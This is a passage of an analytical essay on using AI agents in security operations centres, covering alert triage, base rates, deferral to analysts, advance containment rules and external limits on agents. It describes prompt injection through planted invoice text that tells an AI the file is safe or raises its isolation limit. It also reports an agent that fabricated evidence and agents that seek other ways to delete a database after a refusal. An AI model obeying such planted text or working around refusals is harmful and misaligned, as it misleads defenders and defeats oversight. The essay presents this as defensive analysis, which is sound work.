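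An agent linking events may join unrelated ones into a convincing story, or miss that several small ones belong to one slow attack. In Intezer's data, most cloud alerts came from attackers avoiding detection or keeping their access, and few came from more obvious steps such as moving to other systems. An agent that looks back only one day won't connect a shell opened tonight to a strange login three weeks ago.

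Grouping similar alerts can also spread a mistake. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (Vats, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) describes Carbon Filter, a system that clusters alerts and adjusts the clusters when analysts correct them. The survey credits it with a sixfold improvement in the ratio of useful alerts to noise. But if a real attack falls into a cluster that an analyst has marked as harmless, the attack is labelled harmless too.

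Once the agent has gathered the related events, it tests competing explanations by looking for evidence that would differ between them. A malicious invoice and a badly written macro could both start a shell and contact a new server, but only the invoice would explain why a program is trying the accountant's password on the payroll server. An agent can run many such tests in the time an analyst needs for one. But it can also settle on the first explanation and collect only evidence that supports it, or report evidence that does not exist, as Claude did for the attackers in Anthropic's espionage case. Each claim in the agent's report should therefore cite the log entry that supports it.

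The agent gives its verdict with a confidence, such as a 5 percent chance of an attack. This probability can be compared with the threshold for acting, and it saves the analyst from weighing forty log entries herself. But the number alone doesn't show how much the agent checked. The agent might report 5 percent after examining every record, or after finding half of them missing and nothing suspicious in the rest. The second case deserves a person's attention far more, so the agent should report the missing records separately.

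Finally, the agent closes the alert or escalates it. This step saves the most human time, because an analyst never has to open an alert the agent has closed.

### Closing an alert is a decision

If the agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst corrects the mistake in a few minutes, but if it closes a real one, no person sees the case and the attack continues. Closing an alert can therefore affect the laptop as much as disconnecting it does.

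A SOC can easily overlook this because closing an alert looks like paperwork. Suppose its agent needs an analyst's approval to disconnect a laptop but can close alerts alone. On the five-level scale, the agent is at L2 for containment and perhaps L4 for closing alerts. If it mistakes the malicious invoice for a faulty macro and closes the alert, the attacker keeps access to the laptop, and nobody has approved that decision. The SOC may still call the whole arrangement human in the loop, although the agent settles nearly every alert alone.

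A promotional essay in The Hacker News recommends an agent that investigates every alert, closes the obvious noise and passes about 2 percent to people. The essay is open about the agent's authority: "It does not ask for permission. It produces verdicts." It reserves human judgement for the 2 percent, but the agent decides which alerts those are.

There is a good argument for letting agents triage and investigate alerts, because few SOCs would otherwise have an analyst read every one carefully. The Hacker News reports that about 60 percent of alerts go unreviewed, whether a company runs its own SOC or pays an outside one. A SOC that ignores every alert labelled "low severity" is in effect closing them in bulk, based on a label that a tool assigned before anyone investigated. An agent that examines each one will probably catch attacks that the SOC would have missed, even if it makes mistakes.

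The argument is weaker for alerts that an analyst used to read, because the agent replaces the analyst's check. A wrongly closed alert can also mislead an analyst who searches the records a month later, after money has gone missing. The analyst is more likely to skip it than an ignored alert, because it has a note that an investigation found nothing, while the ignored alert is still marked unread.

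In a human-before-the-loop design, people would decide in advance which kinds of alert the agent may close and what it must check before closing them. The threshold for acting can guide that choice, counting each needless escalation as a few minutes of an analyst's time. But the number of needless escalations depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

### Three missed attacks among 445,000 closed alerts

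The base rate is the share of unexamined alerts that are real attacks. Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million customer alerts offers a starting point for estimating it. Intezer says that its agent escalated under 2 percent of them to a person, and that an organisation with about 450,000 alerts a year can expect 54 real threats among those that look like noise. Intezer sells the agent, so it has an interest in both numbers.

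As an illustration, suppose that 54 of a company's 450,000 alerts are real, or about one in 8,300. Its agent catches 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly escalates 1 percent of harmless alerts. A year's results look like this:

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to a person | 51 | 4,499 | 4,550 |
| Closed by the agent | 3 | 445,447 | 445,450 |
| Total | 54 | 449,946 | 450,000 |

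The analysts receive about 12 cases a day, and roughly one a week is a real attack. The other three are among 445,450 closed alerts, where spot checks would rarely find them.

So an agent that sounds very good still sends up 88 false cases for every real one. The reason is that harmless alerts outnumber attacks so heavily that 1 percent of them is far more than 95 percent of the attacks. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of attacks that the agent catches and *f* the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly escalates, the share of escalated cases that are real is

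*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With these numbers, it comes to 1.1 percent.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single investigation. Suppose a shell that starts from a document is 100 times as common in attacks as in harmless cases. This clue raises the probability of an attack from one in 8,300 to only about 1.2 percent. A second, equally strong clue, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server, raises it to about 55 percent, but only if the two clues are independent. If a badly written macro tends to cause both, the second clue adds little, and an agent that counts it in full will be much too confident.

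Intezer's agent also reached 98 percent "verdict accuracy", according to The Hacker News. Accuracy means little when attacks are this rare. A program that closed all 450,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99.99 percent of the time and catch no attacks. It is unclear from the article how the correct verdicts were determined. If they came from the agent's own investigation, an attack it missed would count as a correct closure. A buyer should ask for *s* and *f* separately, and ask how the vendor found the attacks its agent missed.

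The base rate is also uncertain. The Hacker News calls the 54 threats one percent of 450,000 alerts, but one percent would be 4,500. Intezer's own account makes more sense. Schonberg (2026) says in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that nearly 1 percent of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts, which he estimates at about 50 threats a year. On that reading, the company would have about 5,400 real incidents a year, and the 54 would be only those that began as low-severity alerts.

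With 5,400 real incidents, the same agent would escalate 5,130 of them and about 4,450 false ones, so more than half of the cases analysts saw would be real. They would probably trust the agent much more, but it would also miss 270 attacks a year instead of three.

Schonberg writes that 1.9 percent of low-severity endpoint alerts (those from laptops, servers and similar devices) were real incidents, and also that nearly 2 percent of confirmed endpoint incidents began as low-severity alerts. These are shares of different totals, so both can be about 2 percent only if there are roughly as many low-severity endpoint alerts as confirmed endpoint incidents, which is hard to believe when most such alerts are noise. A SOC should therefore estimate the base rate from its own past cases and redo the calculation for its own alert volume. At 100 alerts a day and the illustrative rate, the same agent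 would escalate about one false case a day and four real ones a year.

Changing the agent's settings can reduce missed attacks at the expense of more false escalations. Suppose the company with 450,000 alerts a year could raise the share of attacks its agent catches from 95 to 99 percent, but this tripled the share of harmless alerts it escalates to 3 percent. Missed attacks would fall from about three a year to one every two years, while false cases would rise from 4,500 to 13,500 a year. If analysts don't have time to read that many cases properly, the company may miss more attacks than before.

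### Learning which cases to hand over

The simplest way to choose which cases go to people is a fixed cut-off, such as escalating every case with more than a 2 percent chance of being an attack. With deferral, the system instead learns to recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong and hands those to a person.

In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested a version that keeps learning from analysts. A conventional prediction model first gives each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. A second model then either accepts that priority or defers the alert to an analyst. This second model learns by reinforcement, receiving a score for each choice and adjusting to earn higher scores. The system also stores the analyst's answers and reuses them when matching alerts arrive.

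In the comparison system, four prediction models voted on each alert, and if fewer than three agreed, the alert went to the analyst. This rule is fixed, so it cannot improve with experience. If the models keep disagreeing about the same harmless nightly backup job, the analyst gets that alert every night.

The simulation covered 12 weeks in a SOC that received about 400 alerts an hour and had a single analyst. She had 48 minutes an hour for review, and each alert took her from 1 minute if it was normal to 4.5 if it was critical. She could therefore review at most 48 alerts an hour, or 10 if all of them were critical, so it mattered a great deal which alerts were deferred. On one public collection of network traffic, the learning system deferred 37 percent fewer alerts than the baseline. Its accuracy on critical alerts was 13 to 16 percent higher on that collection and 60 to 67 percent higher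 on a second one.

The researchers also report overall accuracy with and without normal alerts, because the many easy normal alerts inflate it. On the first collection, accuracy was 99.9 percent with normal alerts and 98.9 percent without, so the error rate was about ten times as high when they were excluded.

The experiment's largest weakness is that its analyst was simulated. Her answers were the correct labels from the data, so she never made a mistake or got tired. This makes the store of past answers in particular look better than it would with a real analyst. The system applies each stored answer to every later match, which is a small case of human before the loop. If a real analyst wrongly marks an attack as normal, the system will repeat her mistake until somebody removes it. The system also sorted alerts using ready-made measurements of network traffic and ran no queries of its own,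 so the experiment tests how well it chooses cases for a person, not how well an agent investigates.

An earlier article by members of the same group gets more credit than its evidence supports. Vats and colleagues credit Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' 2024 article on alert fatigue with a deferral system that cut triage work by over 30 percent. But *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where the group works, describes the article as a "vision paper" that proposes a framework called A²C. According to CSIRO's *Two Papers accepted in Prestigious Journals*, a later article gives A²C three modes: the AI decides alone, it defers to a person, or the two explore the case together. CSIRO says the later work tested A²C on benchmark data, in simulations and in cybersecurity studies, and that A²C did better than automation alone or selective human intervention.

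The survey's figure may come from the 2025 experiment, whose closest result is the 37 percent reduction. That reduction was measured against another automated system, so it does not mean that analysts in a working SOC did a third less triage.

Deferral also can't catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. Jalalvand and colleagues note that prediction models often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A new attack that resembles a nightly backup may look like an easy case, so the system will handle it without the analyst. In a live SOC, the analyst's corrections make this worse because they cover only the alerts that reached her. The system gets better at choosing among cases where its confidence is already low, while nobody corrects the ones it wrongly kept. A SOC could also send the analyst a few high-confidence alerts, though reviewing them would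 take some of her time.

### A competition with known answers

Much of the evidence on agents in working SOCs measures time saved. In Kohgadai's survey, 40 percent of respondents run AI in their SOC, and 72 percent of those report cutting investigation time by at least a quarter. Yet 46 percent of the teams that built their own AI tools have scrapped or replaced them. Sophos (2026), another security vendor, says that AI models cut hours of investigation to minutes for known attack patterns but do not replace the detection systems that find one threat among billions of events. These reports support the claim that agents are fast, but they don't include the number of attacks the agents closed by mistake, which is hard to count in a SOC because nobody has a full list of the attacks.

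Security competitions do have a full list of answers. In a capture-the-flag contest, each task hides a piece of text, the flag, which a team submits to prove it has solved the task. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new tasks. Of the 95 entrants, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. The researchers also gave the tasks to four agents, each run on three Claude models, with no human help.

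The best agent solved 12 of the 17 tasks in about four hours and cost roughly $95 to run. Its 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams. The underlying model made a large difference, as the same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest of the three. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are probably out of date. The tasks most relevant to a SOC were in forensics, where a player reconstructs what happened from files and other traces. The best agent solved three of those four. Agents as a group did worse than people at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code.

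The researchers then asked the best agent's developers to retry the five tasks it had failed, with occasional human hints. They solved two, which raised the score to 5,700 points, enough to have won the contest. In one, the agent was working on a machine without a screen but kept trying to run a program that needed one. A person told it to examine the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest. Tang and colleagues conclude that a fast agent with occasional human guidance is often the most effective arrangement.

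The example shows convincingly how a person can help. She noticed the agent was stuck, and she could fetch something it could not reach. An analyst does much the same when she phones the accountant to ask whether an invoice was expected. But the result is weak evidence that steering works best, because it covers only two tasks, the people giving the hints had built the agent, and they retried only the tasks it had failed. Nobody gave the agent the same extra attempts without hints, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

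The contestants' use of AI also shows that adding a person is not enough. Many had said beforehand that they would work through problems with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole task and ask for a solution. Contestants typically returned the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of the assistant's suggestions. Those with more experience of AI succeeded in 62 percent of their attempts, compared with 27 percent for those with less. The best teams gave the assistant information it lacked, such as a delay in a server's replies that looked deliberate.

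A contest also differs from a live SOC in ways that favour the agent. Every task has a flag, so the agent never has to decide whether there is anything to find. In the illustrative SOC, there is something to find in only one alert in 8,300. The contest also rejects a wrong flag at once and lets the agent try again with little penalty, whereas a SOC agent that wrongly closes the laptop's alert gets no feedback. The contest has no payroll run to interrupt and no attacker who changes tactics when he notices the investigation. The study is good evidence that agents can do demanding technical work quickly, but it doesn't test whether they can safely dismiss alerts.

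### Text planted in the evidence

A SOC agent has to read text that attackers wrote, including emails, file names and even the usernames in failed logins, all of which can end up in the logs. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so it may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The accountant's invoice could contain a line, too faint for her to see, telling any AI system that the document is safe and needs no further checks. An agent might obey that line, even though finding it would make a human analyst more suspicious.

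One precaution is to let the agent read data but give it no tools for actions such as deleting files or sending messages, so a planted instruction cannot make it do either. This does not protect the agent's verdict. An attacker mainly wants the SOC to ignore his activity, and an agent that can only read logs and close alerts can still be tricked into closing the alert about him.

Another precaution is to separate data from instructions. In the simplest version, the software marks where the outside text begins and ends, and tells the model to treat everything between the marks as material to examine. This makes an attack harder, but the model still reads the planted sentence and may still follow it. A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the email but has no tools and can only fill in a fixed form, with fields such as whether the document contains a macro and which addresses it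 contacts. The second plans the investigation and runs searches based on the completed form, without seeing the email. The planted sentence then can't reach the second model directly, although it may still cause the first to fill in the form wrongly.

Neither version helps against false evidence that contains no instruction. An attacker can name a program after the company's backup software and run it when backups normally run. An agent that keeps data and instructions perfectly separate may still mistake it for a backup. In Intezer's data, web pages that used Cloudflare's test for human visitors were more often phishing pages, while Google's version tended to appear on legitimate sites. Attackers could also fool an agent that relied on this pattern by switching to Google's test.

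The agent should therefore give more weight to records that the attacker cannot easily write. A program on the laptop can alter the laptop's logs, but it would have to break into separate network equipment to erase the record of its connection to the payroll server. A SOC can also use planted text as a warning. Invoices rarely contain instructions for an AI system, so a fixed check outside the model could send any alert with such text to a person, whatever the agent's verdict. The check would miss wording that its designers did not foresee.

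## Writing decisions down before an attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. An experienced analyst would probably say that a laptop showing signs of it should come off the network at once. That judgement is sound, but an agent can't apply it until somebody decides which signs count, which laptops are too important to disconnect, how many the agent may disconnect before it stops, and who reconnects them.

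Much of this work consists of setting numerical limits on what an agent is trusted to do by itself. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, Neha Rungta, director of applied science at AWS, asks how large a refund a company would let a support agent make by itself, $100 or perhaps $200. A SOC similarly has to decide how many laptops an agent may act on without human approval.

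### A complete rule for ransomware on laptops

This advance rule is for an imaginary company with 400 laptops. The numbers are invented, and a real SOC would set them from its own records.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A laptop rewrites more than 200 files in one minute, and the new contents look encrypted. |
| Required evidence | A record from outside the laptop. Either the file server logs the same account encrypting shared files, or the network logs a connection to an address that no company machine had contacted before that day. |
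| Permitted action | Cut the laptop off from the network, except for its link to the security service. The agent may not wipe it, delete files or disable accounts. |
| Excluded systems | All servers, which have their own rules, and the three laptops that send payments to the bank. On those three, the agent blocks access to shared files and calls the on-call analyst. |
| Action limit | Ten laptops in any 24 hours. After the tenth, the agent calls the analyst and only blocks further laptops' access to shared files, until a person resets the count. |
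| Duration | Twelve hours, unless a person ends or extends the isolation. |
| Undo | The on-call analyst reconnects the laptop from the security console. The help desk tests this every month. |
| Owner | The head of security operations, by name, with a named deputy. |
| Expiry | 90 days after signing, or as soon as the company changes its backup or encryption software. |
| No answer | The agent calls the deputy after 10 minutes and the owner after 20. Isolations and blocks stay in place meanwhile. |

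The threshold for isolating a laptop was only 0.4 percent, so the trigger alone would usually justify acting. The rule still requires an outside record, because ordinary programs also rewrite files in bulk and every false isolation uses up one of the ten isolations allowed each day. An outside record also makes it harder for an attacker to provoke isolations on purpose, the danger that Enriquez describes in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026). If an attacker succeeds anyway, the daily limit caps the damage.

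The permitted action is deliberately narrow. AWS uses the term "persistent trust grant" for a reviewer's one-time approval that covers later operations of the same pattern. It notes that this moves human judgement to the moment of granting, which is the same idea as human before the loop. AWS advises tying each grant to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. It also warns against "wildcard" grants, which approve every future operation of a type. An approval to "contain infected machines as needed" would be a wildcard grant.

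Exclusions are harder to agree on. Microsoft Defender, a security product, can isolate machines automatically, and administrators can exempt accounts, device groups and network addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent blog post, recommends agreeing on the list with the business and getting it signed, because the SOC can't judge alone who couldn't tolerate a mistaken isolation. A short list signed by the business would take both concerns into account.

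An excluded machine still needs some response. According to trackr.live, Defender treats domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's sign-ins, differently from laptops. It blocks particular kinds of traffic to and from them but leaves their essential functions running. The rule applies the same idea to the three payment laptops.

The duration also involves a trade-off. Defender's isolation ends automatically after a set time, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports, and an operator can end it sooner. The time limit keeps a forgotten false alarm from disrupting someone's work for a week, but it can also reconnect an infected laptop that nobody has cleaned. Twelve hours would cover the night, whereas a four-hour isolation that began at two in the morning would end at six, quite possibly before anyone had looked.

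Isolating a laptop, or undoing the isolation, can fail for technical reasons. Some companies send all of a laptop's traffic through a VPN, an encrypted link to the company network. According to trackr.live, isolating such a laptop cuts it off from Defender's service, so the command to reconnect it may never arrive. A monthly test would find this problem before an employee ran into it. If a laptop is offline when the order to isolate it goes out, Defender retries for up to three days and then stops.

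### An attack, a false alarm and a full count

Suppose the accountant's laptop starts encrypting files at 2:14 a.m. By 2:15 it has rewritten 240 of them, and the file server has logged the same account encrypting shared folders. The laptop is not on the excluded list and the count is zero, so the agent isolates it within seconds. In the 35 minutes that an analyst needed in the earlier example, the laptop would have encrypted another 8,400 files at that speed. The analyst can look at it at 8 a.m., with six hours of isolation left.

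Isolation took a little longer in a real attack that Microsoft describes on QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file that fetched a second program, and Defender isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first serious alert, without an analyst. Connecting the alerts and choosing a response took 102 of those seconds, and the isolation itself took 12. This is one case, chosen by the company that sells the product, so it shows that automatic isolation can be fast but not how often it is. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file before 9:22 and the first alert came at 9:23:20, so the 128 seconds don't include the attacker's head start.

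On a Thursday afternoon, a designer triggers the false alarm by encrypting a folder of 300 drawings and uploading it to a new client's server. This meets both conditions, so the agent isolates her laptop. She calls the help desk, and the analyst opens the two log entries and asks what she was doing. She is back online 25 minutes later. If she uses a Mac, she may take longer to call, because Defender notifies isolated users on Windows but not on macOS or Linux, according to iTnews.

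Even a very good detector will sometimes make this mistake. Microsoft says that Defender keeps its confidence for containment at 99 percent or higher, where confidence means precision, the share of detections that are real. At 99 percent, about one automatic isolation in 100 would be a mistake. The figure covers Microsoft's production data as a whole, so the error rate could be higher at a company full of designers with unusual habits. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

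On Monday at nine, the IT department installs a new backup program on all 400 laptops without telling the SOC. The program encrypts files in place and sends copies to an address the company has never used. The agent isolates ten laptops, its limit, in two minutes. It then blocks the other 390 from shared files and calls the analyst, who recognises the new program and lifts the isolations and blocks. At $200 per laptop, the isolations cost $2,000. Without the limit, the agent would have isolated all 397 laptops outside the excluded list, which would have cost $79,400.

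The agent would have done the same in a real outbreak. From the eleventh laptop on, people would have lost the files on their own machines, although shared files would have been safe. A higher limit would protect more laptops in an outbreak but also let the agent disconnect more by mistake. The period matters too, because a fault that disconnected nine laptops an hour would never reach a limit of ten an hour, but would disconnect 108 over a twelve-hour night.

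### Limits that the agent cannot change

The service that disconnects laptops can enforce this rule by keeping its own count and rejecting the eleventh request, whatever the agent has read. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, an attacker may be able to change it, because the agent also reads text that attackers wrote. For example, an invoice might contain a sentence saying that the limit is now 5,000 laptops, and the agent may act on it.

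AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls for fixed controls outside the agent to decide which tools, operations and data it can reach, because a language model produces likely text and cannot reliably enforce a boundary. In the essay *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Brooker (2026) describes one way to build such controls. The agent runs in a closed environment with a single gateway to the outside, which checks every request against a written policy. Brooker concedes that careful instructions help an agent succeed at its task, but he considers them insufficient for safety.

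His sample policy also illustrates an easy mistake. It lets an agent issue any refund under $500 but checks each one separately, so an agent could issue a thousand refunds of $499 without breaking it. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests allowing only one refund per order, which would help. Similarly, a policy that lets an agent isolate any laptop not on the excluded list would let it isolate all of them, one at a time, unless something outside the agent keeps count.

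Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend blocking every tool call that no policy allows, and sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the agent is. For the payment server, sending these actions to a person works only if an analyst can respond in time or the agent is allowed to block a single address first.

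People still have to write the policies. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released for early testing in late 2026, uses a language model to draft them from a company's procedures and records, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). The service then uses mathematical logic to find conflicts, such as one policy that allows isolating any laptop and another that protects the payment laptops. Before accepting a change, people can see which recorded actions it would have blocked. These checks could catch many drafting errors, but logic can't establish that ten laptops is the right limit.

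Large companies also run agents on several providers' systems. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that companies need to govern these agents as one environment and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. If three products each enforce the ransomware rule's limit of ten laptops separately, they can isolate 30 in total.

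An outside limit can stop an agent from doing too much, but it can't make it act. If planted text convinces the agent that the encryption is a routine backup, the agent will stay within every limit while the ransomware encrypts the files. The ransomware rule reduces this danger because ordinary software can count rewritten files and compare addresses. The company could let that software trigger the isolation and have the language model investigate afterwards.

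### Amazon's three layers

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described a layered version of these limits in a June 2026 interview with The Register. He argued against relying on people to approve each action, because their attention soon fades. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon combines fixed prohibitions on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and limits generated for each task and the user's intent.

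In the laptop case, a fixed prohibition might stop any agent from deleting backups. The containment agent's maximum permissions might cover all 397 laptops outside the excluded list. When it investigates the accountant's laptop, the limits for that task might allow it to isolate only that machine and the two others that opened the same invoice. The agent can do only what all three layers allow.

The limits generated for the task are the most useful layer, and probably the easiest to get wrong. Neither The Next Web nor *Amazon* (Bai, 2026), an Italian account of the interview, explains how Amazon generates them. If a language model sets them after reading the case, text planted in the invoice could widen them. The maximum permissions would still hold, so at worst the agent would wrongly isolate laptops it was already permitted to isolate, which is a good reason for people to set the maximum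 in advance.

Brandwine also described agents that fixate on a bad solution without an attacker's involvement. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete it and build a new one. If Amazon tells the agent only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to delete the database. Amazon got "dramatically better results" by explaining that deletion would disrupt a live system. Explanations are therefore worth including, but because an agent may look for ways around a refusal, there is also a strong argument for enforcing the refusal outside the agent.

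Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs show which employee it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents, according to Observer. The person responsible for a rule written before an attack is its owner, who should have the authority to change it as well as the duty to answer for it.

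Layers only help if someone sets them correctly. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes an outage of an Amazon cost-reporting tool in China that the Financial Times had linked to AI. Amazon instead blamed "misconfigured access controls", so even by its own account, incorrectly set limits took down a live service.

Amazon still requires human approval for some work. After a series of outages, it began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. This fits the time budget better than it fits Brandwine's criticism, because a code change can usually wait a few hours.

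### Refusing access where the data is held

Unlike the ransomware rule, some advance decisions don't depend on recognising an attack. The file service that refused to give a vendor another customer's drawing only had to check whether anyone had authorised the request. Eurasia Review points out that proving a theft may take records from several systems.

A request that nobody authorised should be refused whether the probability of an attack, *p*, is 2 percent or 98 percent, so nobody has to estimate *p* for the threshold rule or wait for an investigation. The refusal also comes before the data leaves, whereas a response to an alert may come too late.

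Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes how this works when an employee uses an agent. The employee signs in, and the agent's requests carry her identity and department to each service that holds data. If a salesperson asks the agent for financial reports, the database denies the request because she isn't allowed to open them herself. Planted text may lead the agent to request the reports, but it doesn't change her permissions. According to Observer, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, thinks an agent should never have more permissions than the employee using it, and he expects many jobs to need fewer.

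How reliable this is depends on where the check happens. AWS acknowledges that one of its document services filters by department in the application, and recommends separate document stores for companies that need stricter isolation.

Access limits also can't stop an attacker who stays within a stolen account's permissions. Ransomware on the accountant's laptop encrypts files she is allowed to change, so the file server accepts the changes. In Microsoft's five-minute case, the attackers signed in as an application, and the vault would have let them read anything that application had permission to read. Access limits reduce what an attacker can reach, and the ransomware rule deals with misuse of the files that are still within reach.

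A company can test these refusals cheaply. Eurasia Review suggests giving a supplier harmless test records, some of them outside its agreed work. The company then checks whether the supplier can finish the job without delays, and whether the service refuses requests for the out-of-scope records before disclosing any of them.

### From replay to release

Even a carefully written rule may behave unexpectedly, so a SOC should test it before an agent can disconnect anyone. The safest start is to replay past incidents and see what the agent would have done. The replay has to hide everything analysts wrote later, or the agent may find the answer in their notes. It should also include ordinary days, because real attacks alone can't reveal false alarms. Replaying the day of the last backup upgrade might have exposed the Monday problem in advance.

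A replay can't show how an attacker would have responded to the isolation, or whether the agent can handle late logs. The next stage is therefore to run the agent on live alerts without letting it act. It records what it would have done while people work the cases as usual. Microsoft does something similar with Defender, testing new detectors in audit mode and then releasing them gradually.

The SOC can then compare the agent's choices with the analysts'. AWS advises recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. As evidence builds up, a company can move one type of operation from prior approval to review afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy. The imaginary company might begin with 20 laptops in the IT department, whose owners can recognise a false alarm, before extending the rule to 100 and then to all 397. It would need separate evidence before extending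 the rule to servers.

How much to automate depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that he would allow far more automation on a system he only experiments with than on a customer's live website. AWS adds that companies should be ready to require human approval again, and that some prohibitions will probably remain however well an agent performs, because the consequences of breaking them are unacceptable.

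### Why near-perfect agreement is not enough

Randall Degges's test for removing human approval is whether an agent agrees with a human reviewer nearly 100 percent of the time. An agent that copies the reviewer's mistakes can score higher on this test than a better agent that avoids them.

Suppose an analyst decides 1,000 cases and gets 30 wrong. One agent, trained on her past decisions, repeats all 30 mistakes and so agrees with her 100 percent of the time. Another agent gets every case right and agrees with her only 97 percent of the time. A company that relied on the agreement score would release the first agent and hold back the second. AWS's record of what happened is valuable because it can show when the analyst and the agent were both wrong, such as when both wanted to isolate a laptop that turned out to be clean.

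Suppose the company does check outcomes, and the agent makes no errors in 300 trials. That sounds like proof, but a flawed agent could also have a lucky run. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

An agent with a 1 percent error rate has a 0.99^300 chance of completing 300 trials without an error, which is about 4.9 percent, or one time in 20. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate when a result this good would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so 300 trials without an error rule out only rates above about 1 percent. At that rate, an agent would take about 1,000 wrong actions in 100,000.

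The general version is the rule of three. Setting (1 − *e*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the highest error rate that the trials leave open is about

*e* = 3/*n*.

The company needs 3,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one error in 1,000. If the agent makes one mistake in 300 trials, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

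Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the action. The payment server's threshold was 91 percent, so isolating it is worthwhile on average if fewer than about 9 percent of isolations are wrong. By the rule of three, about 33 trials without an error would support that. But each trial must be a case where the agent would have isolated a payment server, and most companies would take decades to see 33 of them. Even for laptops, a rule that triggers three times a month would need more than eight years to produce 300 trials. Replays and staged attacks can supply more cases, provided they resemble real ones.

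The trials must also be ones where the error was possible. Suppose an agent closes 300 alerts, and later checks find no missed attack. At the earlier illustrative rate of one real attack in 8,300 alerts, there is only about a 4 percent chance that the 300 contained any attack to miss, so the clean record is almost no evidence of how often the agent misses attacks.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but 300 alerts from one phishing campaign may amount to little more than one trial. It assumes that the agent stays the same as well, so strictly the count of trials restarts from zero after each model update. AWS warns that these updates can change a model's behaviour and recommends testing again after each one.

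High agreement is still a useful early check, because an agent that often disagrees with experienced analysts probably has a fault. But the decision to remove approval should depend on outcomes, the harm errors would cause and whether there have been enough relevant trials. For isolating laptops, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, a company could reasonably remove approval long before agreement reached 100 percent.

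### Attacks and changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to advance rules is that the people who write them can't foresee everything. Suppose that next month criminals copy the company's files and threaten to publish them, but don't encrypt anything. The trigger never occurs, so the agent does nothing. Or suppose the company moves its bank transfers to a new laptop and nobody updates the excluded list. If the agent then isolates that laptop on a false alarm, it stops the payments even though it followed its rule.

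Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident that Amazon traced to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The incident involved software rather than containment, but a policy that a model drafts from an old procedure could go wrong in the same way. Logical checks would not necessarily catch the problem, since outdated rules can still be consistent with each other.

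A narrow rule limits the damage if the rule is wrong. The agent in the example can isolate at most ten laptops, for at most twelve hours. But narrower rules also leave more cases waiting for a person. The average human delay was 7 minutes when the rules covered 80 percent of cases, and it rises to 17.5 minutes if they cover only 50 percent.

An expiry date prompts somebody to review the rule, though an owner who renews 40 rules in an afternoon may not read any of them. If the business changes at a random point in a 90-day period, the rule will be out of date for 45 days on average before the next review. Tying expiry to particular changes can shorten this, but only if the IT department tells the SOC about them, as the Monday backup shows. Greenlight can also propose updates from records of an agent's recent activity. This should help where the business has changed, but those records contain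 little about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The most direct way to handle unfamiliar cases is to send them to an analyst, who can reason about something that no rule covers. But the agent first has to recognise that a case is unfamiliar, and prediction models often make high-confidence predictions on inputs unlike their training data. Even if the agent does recognise it, waiting for a person means that the newest attacks get the slowest response. A reversible holding action, such as blocking access to shared files, would give the analyst some time to read the case, but it would do little if criminals had already copied the files.

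AWS suggests that specialised agents may one day set the limits for other agents, using information that the people who wrote the rules did not have. That could make the limits more adaptable, but a model that attackers can mislead would again control them. For an attack that is new and fast, the most dependable decision to make in advance is probably what each account can reach, because that limit still applies when nobody recognises the attack.

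## Keeping the human decision a real one

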